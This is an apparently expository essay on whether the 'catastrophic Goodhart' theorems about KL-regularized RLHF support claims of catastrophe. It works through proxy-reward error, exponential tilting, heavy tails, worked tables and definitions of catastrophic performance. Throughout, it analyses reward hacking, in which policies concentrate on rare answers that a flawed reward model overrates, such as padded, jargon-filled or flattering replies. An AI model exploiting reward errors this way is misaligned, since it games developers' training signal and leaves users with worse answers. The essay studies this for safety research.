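# Whether zero true gain from KL-regularized optimization supports claims of catastrophe

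## Optimizing a flawed score while staying close to a base model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using people's judgements of their answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can respond to a user's questions. They then collect human judgements about which of two answers is better, and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. This last step produces far more answers than people could rate, so developers rely on the reward model's scores, which are estimates and sometimes wrong.

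In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite ordinary answers to strengthen one superficial feature while keeping the rest roughly the same. In an answer about the benefits of exercise, the plain version mentions healthy blood pressure and body weight, while the jargon version says that physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Human raters, four reward models and three chat models acting as judges then compared the two versions of each answer. Across five features (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness), the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with it more than half the time. Lambert also mentions stranger failures, such as language models that learn to repeat rare word fragments because a quirk of the reward model gives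 them high scores.

### True utility, proxy reward and error

Fix one question and consider every answer a model might give to it. Each answer has a true utility V, which is how good it really is by the standard the designer cares about, and a proxy reward U, which is the score that training actually optimizes. The error X is the proxy reward minus the true utility, so

U = V + X,

and a positive X means that the score overrates the answer. This is the set-up of Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, who point out that optimizing U mixes optimization for V, which the designer wants, with optimization for X, which is no use to anyone. How the mixture turns out depends on the joint distribution of V and X, that is, on how often large errors occur and what sort of answers they fall on.

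A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and this distribution is its policy. The base policy is the policy before the round of optimization in question. Developers usually start this round from a model they have already taught to follow instructions. The average true utility under the base policy is the prior level. Utility has no natural zero, so Kwa and colleagues set zero at the prior level. When they write that V goes to 0, they mean that true utility returns to the prior level, which may be quite good if the base model was good.

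### The KL penalty

A reward model learns from answers that resemble the base policy's, and its scores are most reliable on answers of that kind. Developers therefore usually penalize the new policy for moving away from the base policy. The standard measure of movement, which Lambert finds in most RLHF implementations as of 2026, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

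where π is the new policy, π₀ the base policy, and the sum runs over all answers y. In words: take the logarithm of how many times likelier the new policy makes each answer, then average these logarithms using the new policy's own probabilities. The unit is the nat.

Suppose the base policy gives a plain answer 90% of the time and a padded answer 10% of the time, while the new policy gives each half the time. The KL divergence of the new policy from the base is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats. For a policy that always gives the padded answer, it is ln 10 = 2.3 nats. KL divergence is only loosely a distance because it is not symmetric, and swapping the two policies in the first example gives 0.37 nats.

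Because the average uses the new policy's probabilities, a policy can give a rare answer far more often while adding little divergence, as long as the answer stays fairly rare. Suppose the base policy gives an answer one time in a million. A policy that gives it one time in a hundred, and otherwise behaves like the base policy, has a divergence of only 0.08 nats. A policy that always gives it has a divergence of 13.8 nats.

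Training then looks for the policy that maximizes

E[U] − β·KL(π‖π₀),

the average proxy reward minus the penalty, with β > 0 setting the penalty's strength. A large β holds the policy near the base policy, and a small β means strong optimization. Not everyone adds the penalty. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave it out of their own algorithm and correct the reward signal instead, on the ground that a penalty merely restricts how far training optimizes the same faulty proxy.

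### Exponential tilting

When the objective has an optimum, the optimum has a simple form. Multiply each answer's base probability by exp(U/β), then divide by the total, Z, so that the probabilities again sum to one:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(U(y)/β) / Z.

This operation is exponential tilting. To see why it is optimal, solve the formula for the reward, which gives U = β·ln(π*/π₀) + β·ln Z, and substitute that into the objective for an arbitrary policy π. The terms rearrange to

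E[U] − β·KL(π‖π₀) = β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The term β·ln Z is the same for every policy. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only between identical distributions, so the right-hand side is largest when π equals π*. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the argument in this form. The argument requires Z to be finite, which is always true when the set of possible answers is finite. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) works in that setting. (Its β is the inverse of the one here, so a large β there means strong optimization.) A real training run only approximates the tilted policy, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls tilting an idealized form of KL-regularized reinforcement learning.

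An invented example with three answers shows what tilting does. The score is exactly right for a careless answer and a good one, but it badly overrates a padded answer that the base policy gives one time in a hundred.

| | V | X | U | Base policy | β = 2 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 49.5% | 25.2% | 0.2% |
| Good answer | 2 | 0 | 2 | 49.5% | 68.6% | 10.9% |
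| Padded answer | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1.0% | 6.2% | 88.9% |
| Average proxy reward | | | | 1.04 | 1.68 | 4.66 |
| Average true utility | | | | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.11 |
| KL divergence (nats) | | | | 0 | 0.17 | 3.81 |

At β = 2, the multipliers for the three answers are 1, 2.7 and 12.2. The padded answer gets the largest boost, but its starting probability is so low that the good answer ends up with most of the probability, and average true utility rises from 1.00 to 1.43. At β = 0.5, the multipliers are 1, 55 and about 22,000, and the padded answer becomes the most likely. As β approaches zero, the probability of the padded answer approaches 1, average proxy reward approaches 5, and average true utility approaches 1.00, its value under the prior.

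A developer would struggle to predict this from the base policy's ordinary output. The average error there is 0.04, and a developer who checked fifty answers would have a 60% chance of finding no padded answers. Dandapanthula and colleagues study this situation, in which an automated judge agrees with the true reward on typical outputs but overrates a few rare ones, and training concentrates on those few.

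True utility returns to exactly 1.00 only because the padded answer happens to be worth as much as the base policy's average. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a similar example in which quality ends up below the base policy's average. His base policy gives two reasonable outputs 49% of the time each and a third output 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their proxy rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Reward and quality are positively correlated under the base policy, but the worst output has the highest reward, so average quality falls from 0.743 to 0.4 as the penalty weakens. In both examples, tilting responds only to U, and the true value of the overrated output determines whether true utility ends up at the prior level or far below it.

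### Heavy and light tails

In both examples the error has an upper limit. If errors can be arbitrarily large, the outcome depends on how quickly they become rare as they grow, which is a property of the distribution's tail. The table shows how much this differs among three standard distributions. It gives the probability of exceeding a threshold for a standard normal distribution, an exponential distribution with mean 1, and a Pareto distribution in which the probability of exceeding x is 1/x² for x of at least 1.

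| Threshold | Normal | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0067 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.000045 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | 0.000000002 | 0.0025 |

Going from 10 to 20 makes the Pareto event four times rarer, the exponential event about 22,000 times rarer, and the normal event around 10⁶⁵ times rarer.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Formally, Kwa and colleagues require that e^(tx) times the probability of exceeding x grow without limit as x grows, for every positive t. The Pareto distribution meets this condition because its tail probability falls as a power of x, and an exponential outgrows any power. The normal distribution fails it for every t, and the exponential distribution in the table fails it at t = 0.5, where the product shrinks to zero, so both are light-tailed. Heavy tails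 also change how a large sum usually arises. If two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a very large sum, the most likely reason is that one is enormous and the other ordinary.

The condition matters for tilting because Z is the average of exp(U/β) under the base policy. Z is finite at every β if U has a normal distribution, but only when β is above 1 if U has the exponential distribution in the table. If U has a heavy upper tail, Z is infinite at every β, so no tilted policy exists however strong the penalty is. Kwa and colleagues prove their no-gain result for this heavy-tailed case. In that result, proxy reward grows without limit while true utility stays at the prior level.

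A language model with a limit on answer length has finitely many possible answers, so its reward has a maximum and cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues treat a reward as heavy-tailed in practice if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its actual range.

### Goodhart's law

The general worry predates language models. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, noted that statistical regularities tend to break down when an authority tries to use them for control. Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known wording in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Both versions cover many different failures, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts into four kinds.

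Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise. If a proxy equals the goal plus random error, selecting for a high proxy also selects for a high error, so the goal falls short of the proxy score. This happens with any inexact measure, but in the simple model, where the noise is normally distributed, selection still tends to raise the goal.

In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. One example is an instrument that reads too low when the wind is stronger than it was built for. Gans's three outputs also fit this description.

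Causal Goodhart comes from intervening on the system. For example, a teacher who alters grades raises the measure without changing how much students have learned.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals, who acts on the proxy or exploits the regulator's reliance on it. In the usual example, which may be apocryphal, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed them.

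The heavy-tailed error in the no-gain theorems is closest to the regressional kind, but with a much fatter tail than normally distributed noise. This affects how alarming the theorems are. Manheim and Garrabrant count a proxy as overused once further optimization is "ineffective or harmful", and only "harmful" describes a loss. In the no-gain result the optimization is ineffective, since Kwa and colleagues describe the outcome as "no better than not optimizing at all". They nonetheless named it "catastrophic Goodhart", and whether the adjective fits is open to dispute. If strong optimization leaves true utility where it began, does that support a claim of catastrophe, and if not, what further premises would?

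## What the theorems prove: unlimited reward and no true gain

The no-gain result combines two facts that Kwa and colleagues prove separately. When the proxy reward's error is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an enormous average proxy reward while staying almost identical to the base policy. A policy that close to the base policy can improve average true utility only slightly if true utility is light-tailed.

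### Theorem 1: a high average at almost no divergence

Theorem 1 applies to any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. For any M and any ε > 0, there is a second distribution whose mean exceeds M and whose KL divergence from the first is below ε.

The proof constructs the new distribution by reweighting the original one. We shift the scale so that the original mean is zero, then choose a number c and a threshold t larger than c. We give the outcomes above t a total probability of c/t and the rest a total of 1 − c/t, without changing the relative probabilities within each group.

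The outcomes above t add more than (c/t)·t = c to the new mean. The rest add almost nothing when t is large, because their average approaches the original mean of zero. The new mean is therefore at least about c.

To find the divergence, write p(t) for the original probability of exceeding t. All the probabilities within a group change by the same factor, so the KL divergence has just two terms:

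KL = (1 − c/t)·ln[(1 − c/t)/(1 − p(t))] + (c/t)·ln[(c/t)/p(t)].

The first term goes to zero as t grows, since 1 − c/t and 1 − p(t) both approach 1. The second is smaller than (c/t)·ln(1/p(t)), because c/t is below 1. By the definition of a heavy tail, p(t) eventually exceeds e^(−a·t) for every positive a, so ln(1/p(t)) eventually falls below a·t, and the second term falls below a·c. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the divergence goes to zero.

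The table gives the divergence for c = 10 and three base distributions. The Pareto distribution here has p(t) = 1/t³, a thinner tail than the one in the previous section. The construction raises the Pareto mean by about 15, because outcomes above t average 1.5t, and raises the other two means by about 10.

| Threshold t | Pareto (nats) | Exponential (nats) | Normal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 9.94 | 5,000 |
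| 100,000 | 0.0024 | 10.00 | 500,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.000034 | 10.00 | 50,000,000 |

As the threshold increases, the KL divergence needed for the same rise falls for the Pareto distribution and grows for the normal distribution. For the exponential distribution, which is the boundary case, it approaches c nats.

The value of c can grow slowly with t instead of staying fixed. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped but has power-law tails. They give the outcomes above t a probability of 1/t^0.8. The mean then grows without limit, roughly as t^0.2, while the divergence still goes to zero.

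Average reward can grow without limit even when the tail is lighter than a power law. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use draws that exceed x with probability exp(−x^θ), where θ is between 0 and 1. Their selection rule takes the largest of n draws with probability c/ln n, and otherwise picks a draw at random. As n grows, the rule's KL divergence from purely random choice stays bounded, but the average selected value grows at least as fast as (ln n)^(1/θ − 1), which is ln n when θ = 1/2.

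### Theorem 2: true utility stays near the prior level

Theorem 2 covers light-tailed quantities, and Kwa and colleagues apply it to true utility, V. If V is light-tailed under the base policy, a limit on the KL divergence also limits how high the average of V can go. As the divergence goes to zero, so does the possible gain in that average.

The identity behind exponential tilting also holds with V in place of U. It implies that E[V] is at most β·KL(π‖π₀) + β·ln Z_V, where Z_V is the normalizing total for a tilt towards V. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) derives the same ceiling for a finite set of policies, with equality only for the tilted one. Here β is only a device for obtaining the bound, and any value that keeps Z_V finite will do. If V has a standard normal distribution, ln Z_V is 1/(2β²), and the best choice of β gives

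E[V] ≤ √(2·KL).

The Pareto policy with a threshold of 100,000 has a divergence of 0.0024 nats. It raises the average error by 15 but can raise average true utility by at most 0.07. Increasing the threshold to 10,000,000 lowers that limit to 0.008, while the average error still rises by 15.

### Theorem 3 and Corollary 1: language models

Theorem 1 concerns a distribution of numbers. Theorem 3 extends the result to language models, which choose one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. Kwa and colleagues treat writing an answer as a sequence of decisions, each of which adds a token to the text so far. Once a token is chosen, adding it involves no further chance, and the reward depends only on the finished text.

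The proof of Theorem 3 starts with the base policy's distribution over finished texts and reweights it as in Theorem 1, using one multiplier for texts with rewards above t and another for all other texts. Texts with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, so the divergence between the two distributions of texts is the same as the divergence between the two distributions of rewards. The proof then constructs a language model that produces the reweighted distribution exactly. After any partial text, the model gives each possible next token a probability equal to that token's share of the new probability of all finished texts that begin with the partial text. Therefore, if the reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy and has a finite mean, there is a policy with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small divergence from the base policy.

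Corollary 1 combines this with Theorem 2. Suppose true utility is light-tailed and the errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed. Then, along a sequence of policies whose divergence goes to zero, average proxy reward can go to infinity while average true utility approaches a value "no higher than the base policy".

That wording gives an upper bound. The light-tail condition on V concerns only very large values, so it rules out a large gain at small KL divergence but permits a large loss. If −V is also light-tailed, Theorem 2 applies to −V, and true utility must converge to the prior level itself. A normal distribution meets both conditions.

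If V has a heavy lower tail, Theorem 1 applies to −V. Suppose the probability that V falls below −x is 1/x³. A policy can then lower average true utility by 15 or by 15,000, at a vanishing divergence, by moving a little probability onto disastrous answers. It can also move a little onto wildly overrated answers, so that proxy reward still goes to infinity. Corollary 1 allows this. But the training objective doesn't favour the shift towards disastrous answers, since a lower V means a lower U. Kwa and colleagues are most careful about this in their introduction, which describes the policies with unlimited reward and vanishing divergence as having "undetermined V". Elsewhere they write that true utility goes to zero, meaning the prior level. The post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* has an approximate equality in the same place.

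### What exists and what training finds

Theorem 3 also explains why no tilted policy exists when U is heavy-tailed. For any β and any target value, some policy has a high enough reward and a small enough divergence to push the objective above the target, so the objective has no maximum. Corollary 1 therefore describes a family of policies that score higher and higher on the objective, rather than a single optimal policy.

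Other families of policies do just as well on the objective. Suppose V is standard normal and independent of a heavy-tailed X. Tilting V alone to give it mean v adds v²/2 nats of KL divergence, and by Theorem 1 the average error can then rise by an arbitrarily large amount with almost no further divergence. The objective can therefore exceed any target whether v is 0, 5 or −5, even though v = −5 is harmful and adds 12.5 nats. A very high objective value is thus compatible with any level of true utility, and the no-gain result follows only for policies whose divergence also goes to zero.

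Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the low-divergence policies "just one family of high-performing policies" and writing that the outcome depends on training dynamics. They think it more likely that reward and divergence both go to infinity, in which case true utility might also go to infinity. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, likewise summarize the theorem as a claim that such a low-divergence policy exists.

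A training run also has to find these policies from the answers it samples. In the Pareto example, an answer with an error above 100,000 has a base probability of 10⁻¹⁵, so a run that sampled from the base policy would need around 10¹⁵ answers to produce one. Training might reach such an answer sooner by reinforcing smaller errors first and then progressively larger ones, but that depends on the model and the algorithm, which the theorem doesn't cover.

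Kwa and colleagues do describe settings in which they expect no true gain. In one, training maximizes a bounded function of the average reward, such as a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve that levels off), minus the KL penalty. Once the average reward is very high, raising it further adds almost nothing, so the only way to improve the objective is to reduce the divergence. Every near-optimal policy is then close to the base policy, and Theorem 2 rules out more than a slight gain. The function must be applied to the average, because applying it to each answer's reward separately would bound the rewards and remove the heavy tail.

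In another setting, the developer caps the divergence at a fixed value, or keeps adjusting β to hold it near a target, as some implementations do. Kwa and colleagues imagine a model that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits an error, and how large an error it exploits. Larger errors add much more reward but little divergence. The model can offset the added divergence by exploiting errors less often or by lowering the quality of its answers, and once rewards are large, lowering quality loses much less reward than exploiting errors less often. Kwa and colleagues think true utility probably ends up near the prior level, but they do not prove it.

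They add that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the problem, and the reward models they tested looked light-tailed. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves performance bounds for KL-regularized learning from imperfect rewards, but assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work.

### A clipped example

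Rewards in practice have a maximum, so an exact optimum exists and it is possible to calculate what it does. Let V be standard normal. Let X be independent of V, with a probability of x⁻³ of exceeding x, for x of at least 1, and clip it at 10⁶ by replacing every larger error with 10⁶. Under the base policy an error hits this limit with probability 10⁻¹⁸. (A developer could clip only the score, but clipping the error keeps it independent of V and makes the calculation exact.)

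Write λ = 1/β for the strength of the tilt. Tilting multiplies the probability of each pair of values by exp(λV)·exp(λX). For a standard normal V, the first factor moves the mean to exactly λ. The second multiplies the weight of the largest error by exp(10⁶·λ). That weight catches up with the weight of ordinary errors when 10⁻¹⁸·exp(10⁶·λ) = 1, which gives

λ = 18·ln 10 / 10⁶ ≈ 41/10⁶.

| Tilt strength λ | Share of answers at the largest error | Average error | Gain in true utility | KL divergence (nats) |
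|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 30/10⁶ | 0.001% | 13 | 0.00003 | 0.0003 |
| 35/10⁶ | 0.16% | 1,700 | 0.000035 | 0.06 |
| 41.4/10⁶ | about half | about 500,000 | 0.00004 | about 21 |
| 50/10⁶ | 94% | 998,000 | 0.00005 | 41 |

When the largest error takes over, true utility has risen by 0.00004. Optimizing V alone with the same 21 nats would have raised it by more than 6. A higher limit makes the gain at takeover smaller, because for a large limit B the takeover comes at a tilt strength of about 3·ln(B)/B. With B = 10⁹, the gain is around 0.00000006.

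After the takeover, however, the error cannot grow any further, while true utility keeps rising with λ. At β = 1, average true utility is one unit above the prior level, the divergence is about 42 nats, and almost every answer has an error of one million. The outcome depends on whether the developer fixes β or the divergence. Fixing β at 1 gives a real improvement, along with absurd scores. Adjusting β to keep the divergence at 10 nats gives essentially no improvement, because raising the error uses up all 10 nats.

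The example also shows that a maximum reward helps only if it is low enough. If the largest possible error were 10, the takeover would come at a tilt strength of about 0.9, by which point true utility would have risen by 0.9. But a low maximum can cause problems when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses if its developers clipped its reward.

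### Independence rules out harm

True utility never fell below the prior level in the clipped example, at any strength of tilting. This follows from independence. Suppose V has density f(v) and X has density g(x) under the base policy. Independence makes the joint density f(v)·g(x), and tilting turns it into a multiple of

f(v)·e^(λv) · g(x)·e^(λx).

Summing over all values of the error x gives the new distribution of V. The part that involves x sums to the same constant for every v, so it cancels when the distribution is normalized and leaves f(v)·e^(λv). This is the distribution V would have had if the developer had tilted towards true utility directly. Its mean rises with λ at a rate equal to its variance under the tilted policy, which is never negative, so mean true utility cannot fall below its prior level. Gans treats the general case, in which the spurious part of a reward adds an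 extra factor to the tilt. That factor depends on how the spurious part varies with true quality. If the two are independent, the factor is the same at every quality and cancels.

The conclusion holds well beyond tilting. Take any rule that multiplies each answer's base probability by a factor h(U) that never decreases as U rises. Answers with true utility v get an average multiplier of w(v) = E[h(v + X)]. Under independence X has the same distribution at every v, so w(v) never decreases as v rises. Now draw two values, V and V′, independently from the base policy. The product

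(V − V′)·(w(V) − w(V′))

is never negative, because its two factors never have opposite signs. Its average is 2·E[V·w(V)] − 2·E[V]·E[w(V)], so E[V·w(V)]/E[w(V)] is at least E[V]. The left-hand side is the new average true utility and the right-hand side is the prior level.

This covers tilting, accepting only answers that score above a threshold, and keeping the highest-scoring of several sampled answers. It also covers Zhang and colleagues' proposal to replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. The optimum under their constraint gives no probability to answers whose reward is below a threshold, and multiplies the base probability of each other answer by a power of the amount by which its reward exceeds the threshold.

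The reweighting in Theorem 3 has the same form for large t. Under independence, the policies that Kwa and colleagues construct therefore cannot have true utility below the prior level, and Theorem 2 keeps them from ending up above it. Their true utility converges to exactly the prior level, even if V has a heavy lower tail. This argument does not cover every high-scoring policy. The policy with v = −5 is built to favour answers with low true utility, which no rule based on the score alone would do if errors were independent.

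Theorem 5, from the authors' 2023 posts, covers selecting only answers with X + V ≥ t. It assumes that V and X are independent, that V has a finite mean, and that X is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. V's tail must also be thinner than X's by more than a factor of t. Under these conditions, the average V of the selected answers approaches the average V of all answers as t grows.

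The reason is that, far out in a heavy tail, a small change in the required error barely changes the probability of reaching it. An answer with true utility v passes the threshold t if its error is at least t − v, so its weight is proportional to the probability of such an error. With the unclipped Pareto error of the last example and a threshold of 1,000, an answer with V = 5 is only 1.5% more likely to pass than one with V = 0, so selection barely favors it. The proof must also show that unusual values of V have little effect on the average. Very negative values are rare. An answer with a moderately large V still needs a large error, and that combination is much less likely than a large error alone. Values of V large enough to pass with little error are too rare to matter, because V has a thinner tail than the error.

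The next table applies this to a standard normal V and the same unclipped error.

| Score threshold | Share of answers that pass | Average true utility of those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 9.5% | 1.28 |
| 5 | 1.1% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.11% | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000001% | 0.003 |

Mild selection raises true utility here. Stricter selection loses that gain, but true utility only falls back towards the prior level, not below it, so this counts as a decline rather than harm.

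Papers label this pattern differently. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the same additive model and finds that when the error has a thicker power-law tail than the goal, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top values of the measure. It calls this the strong form of Goodhart's law. Majka and El-Mhamdi use "strong" only when the goal falls to its minimum, and "weak" when it stays below some level short of its maximum. They classify a light-tailed goal with an independent heavy-tailed error as weak in their summary of earlier results.

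Theorem 4 is the favourable counterpart. If V and X are independent, V has no upper limit, and both have tails thin enough for a tilted policy to exist at every β, then true utility under that policy goes to infinity as the penalty weakens. The formal statement omits independence, but the paper's discussion requires it, and the result can fail without it. For example, if X = −2V, the score is −V, so tilting drives true utility down.

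Kwa and colleagues write that independence "seems to be violated in practice", so its protection against harm may be missing where errors depend on how good an answer is.

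## What returning to the starting level means

People disagree about how bad it would be if independence held and optimization left true utility where it began, mostly because they have different ideas of what the starting level is.

### The dispute over the name

The name "catastrophic Goodhart" dates from *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong by Drake Thomas, who later wrote the paper with Kwa and Garriga-Alonso. Thomas used the name there because strong selection leaves true utility as low as no selection would.

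A commenter who admired the mathematics objected to the word "catastrophic", which they would keep for outcomes much worse than average, such as an AI that takes the world apart for raw materials. In their view, an AI that ends up back at the starting level has more or less left people alone, which "isn't very bad". The commenter also imagined that a company such as OpenAI might take the theorems to mean that optimization does no harm even in the worst case, and so proceed at full speed.

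One author replied that they had considered this connotation but could not think of a better name. They meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", a standard machine learning term. A model that learns task B after task A may completely forget how to do task A, but it does not then do A much worse than chance.

The no-gain result only partly resembles forgetting. Forgetting destroys an ability that the model had before the new training began, but in the no-gain result, average true utility ends at the base policy's level. The decline on the way there does resemble forgetting, because stricter selection loses the gain that mild selection brought.

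The author also explained why they had not proved a worse outcome. They wanted to study regressional Goodhart, so they assumed that errors were independent of true utility, and under that assumption selecting by score cannot push true utility below the prior level. They found it more interesting that even independent errors could cancel the whole benefit. The author thought extremal Goodhart was more important overall, but modelling it would require an assumption about how errors depend on true utility, and they could not find a simple one. Another commenter, leogao, thought such dependence was much more likely to cause trouble than heavy-tailed independent noise.

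The theorems assume independence, which rules out harm, so they do not describe a worst case. To rely on that assumption, the imagined company would have to show that its reward model's errors are unrelated to how good the answers are, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that this is true in practice. Without independence, the company is left with Corollary 1, which gives an upper bound on true utility but no lower bound.

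The author's last point was that returning to the starting level could itself be bad. Developers start with a pretrained model and try to align it afterwards, so if their methods add no utility, the result is no more aligned than the base model, which would be a bad outcome for OpenAI. The commenter seemed to picture the average outcome as that of a random policy, which cannot do much damage. But a superintelligent model might be able to do almost anything, and in that case, the author suggested, it might be better to think of the prior as "irreversibly putting the world in a random state", which would be a global catastrophe.

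That reply mentions a harmless random policy, an unaligned base model and a randomly arranged world. These are very different starting points, and the no-gain result applies only to the base model.

### Four levels of comparison

Let V_base be the prior level, V_none the value if nobody deploys the system, and V_after the value if somebody deploys it after training. Then

V_after − V_none = (V_after − V_base) + (V_base − V_none).

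The no-gain result sets the first bracket to zero. The second bracket depends on what the base policy does in the world, which the theorems don't address.

Kwa and colleagues measure gain against the base model's behaviour, so zero gain means that training made no difference on average. The developer still has the helpful assistant or dangerous model they started with, apart from some rare and wildly overrated answers. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) raises a related problem with Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, which compares a policy with a chosen reference policy. If the reference policy is good, a policy can do worse than it without doing any damage. Likewise, matching a bad reference policy does not make a policy safe.

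If the starting level is **no deployment**, zero gain means that the system is useless on balance and events go as they would have without it. This is probably closest to what the commenter meant by leaving people alone. It differs slightly from keeping the world as it is today, because people would have gone on improving things without the system.

Reinforcement learning researchers often set zero at the score that random actions get. In 2015, for example, Mnih and colleagues scaled scores so that random actions got 0 and a human got 1. A system with zero gain over random actions is incompetent. Whether it is also dangerous depends on how much random actions can change in its environment.

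If the starting level is a world arranged without regard to human wishes, zero gain would be a catastrophe, because a system that does no better than this would have undone everything that makes the present world suit people better than an arbitrary one. The author's phrase about a random state brings this level to mind.

### Baseline value and orthogonal value

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophic performance using two of these levels, no deployment and the world arranged without regard to human wishes. They point out that theoretical work usually compares an agent with the best achievable performance. An agent can fall short of the best without causing a loss, so that comparison cannot distinguish a disappointing agent from a disastrous one.

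The baseline value, V∅, is the expected total of the designer's true rewards if nobody deploys the agent. The total starts from the moment the agent becomes available, and later rewards count for less. The expectation covers the designer's uncertainty about the world and about how to write down their own preferences. Marklund and colleagues assume that a designer could specify those preferences correctly given enough time, but does not know the right specification at the outset.

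The orthogonal value, V⊥, is the expected value of a course of events that is statistically independent of the designer's preferences. Many courses of events meet that condition, so the definition uses the one whose probability distribution has the shortest description as a computer program. The real world is far from independent of human preferences, because people have shaped it to suit themselves and still do, and because they evolved to want some of what was already there, such as oxygen.

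Performance V is η-catastrophic, for a number η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ η·V⊥ + (1 − η)·V∅.

The definition makes sense only if the baseline value is higher than the orthogonal value. In that case, η measures the fraction of the gap between them that the agent loses. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves things slightly below the baseline value, so it loses a tiny fraction of the gap. An agent that lowers the value to the orthogonal value loses all of it. Whoever applies the definition must decide how large a loss counts as a catastrophe.

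Marklund and colleagues calculate the orthogonal and baseline values for a 48-by-48 grid whose edges wrap around. One randomly placed cell is the best state of the world and another is the worst, and reward depends on how near the current state is to each. Human activity has already brought the state near the best cell and tends to move it closer. A course of events that ignores both cells is equally likely to be near either, so its expected reward is zero at every step and the orthogonal value is zero. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from continued improvement.

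These numbers depend heavily on the baseline including future human progress. An agent that froze the state would be worth 4.1, a loss of 47% of the gap, even though nothing would get worse than it is today. The scale also uses averages, so an agent with a one-in-ten chance of losing the whole gap gets the same score as one that is certain to lose a tenth of it.

Marklund and colleagues admit that nobody would recognize a position on a grid as a catastrophe, so they give a more intuitive example from the computer game Minecraft. They imagine a world of a billion cells, each containing one of 440 kinds of block, in which a human player has spent a long time building a city. Choosing every block uniformly at random would almost certainly leave no buildings or parks. By their count, a Python program for this uniform distribution needs only 12 symbols beyond the standard opening and closing.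 They argue informally that no program that short could describe a city the designer would want, so the simplest distribution, whatever it is, would also destroy the city.

A program that short could not describe the designer's worst nightmare either. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a designer with a phobia of spiders, who would rather have no city than one whose buildings all look like giant spiders. The orthogonal value is therefore much better than the worst possible value. The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the ideal city has the shortest description. Marklund and colleagues consider such languages pathological, but they leave open why simple states in ordinary languages should be undesirable.

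*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) does use the worst case. It studies when an imperfect alignment method lets through an agent with a catastrophic value function. According to Marklund and colleagues, it defines a full catastrophe as performance equal to the worst possible, and a partial catastrophe as performance at or below a chosen threshold. By the first standard, a return to the prior level would be catastrophic only if no policy could be worse than the base policy. Marklund and colleagues reject that standard because the usual worry about AI is indifference, not malice. They compare this to people cutting down a rainforest, which is a disaster for the animals but a smaller one than deliberate torture would be.

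An invented example shows where the no-gain result falls on their scale. Set the baseline value at 100 and the orthogonal value at 0.

| Base policy | Value if deployed | Share of the gap lost |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | 104 | None |
| Robot that falls over | 99 | 1% |
| Competent agent with an unrelated goal | 5 | 95% |

Training with zero gain leaves every number in the table unchanged. The theorems apply equally to the first row, which is a modest benefit, and the last row, which is a catastrophe.

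### Random actions and random goals

The author's suggestion about superintelligent models amounts to placing a capable enough base policy in the last row. The earlier paper *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) provides a way to test this, because it distinguishes random behaviour from competent pursuit of a random goal.

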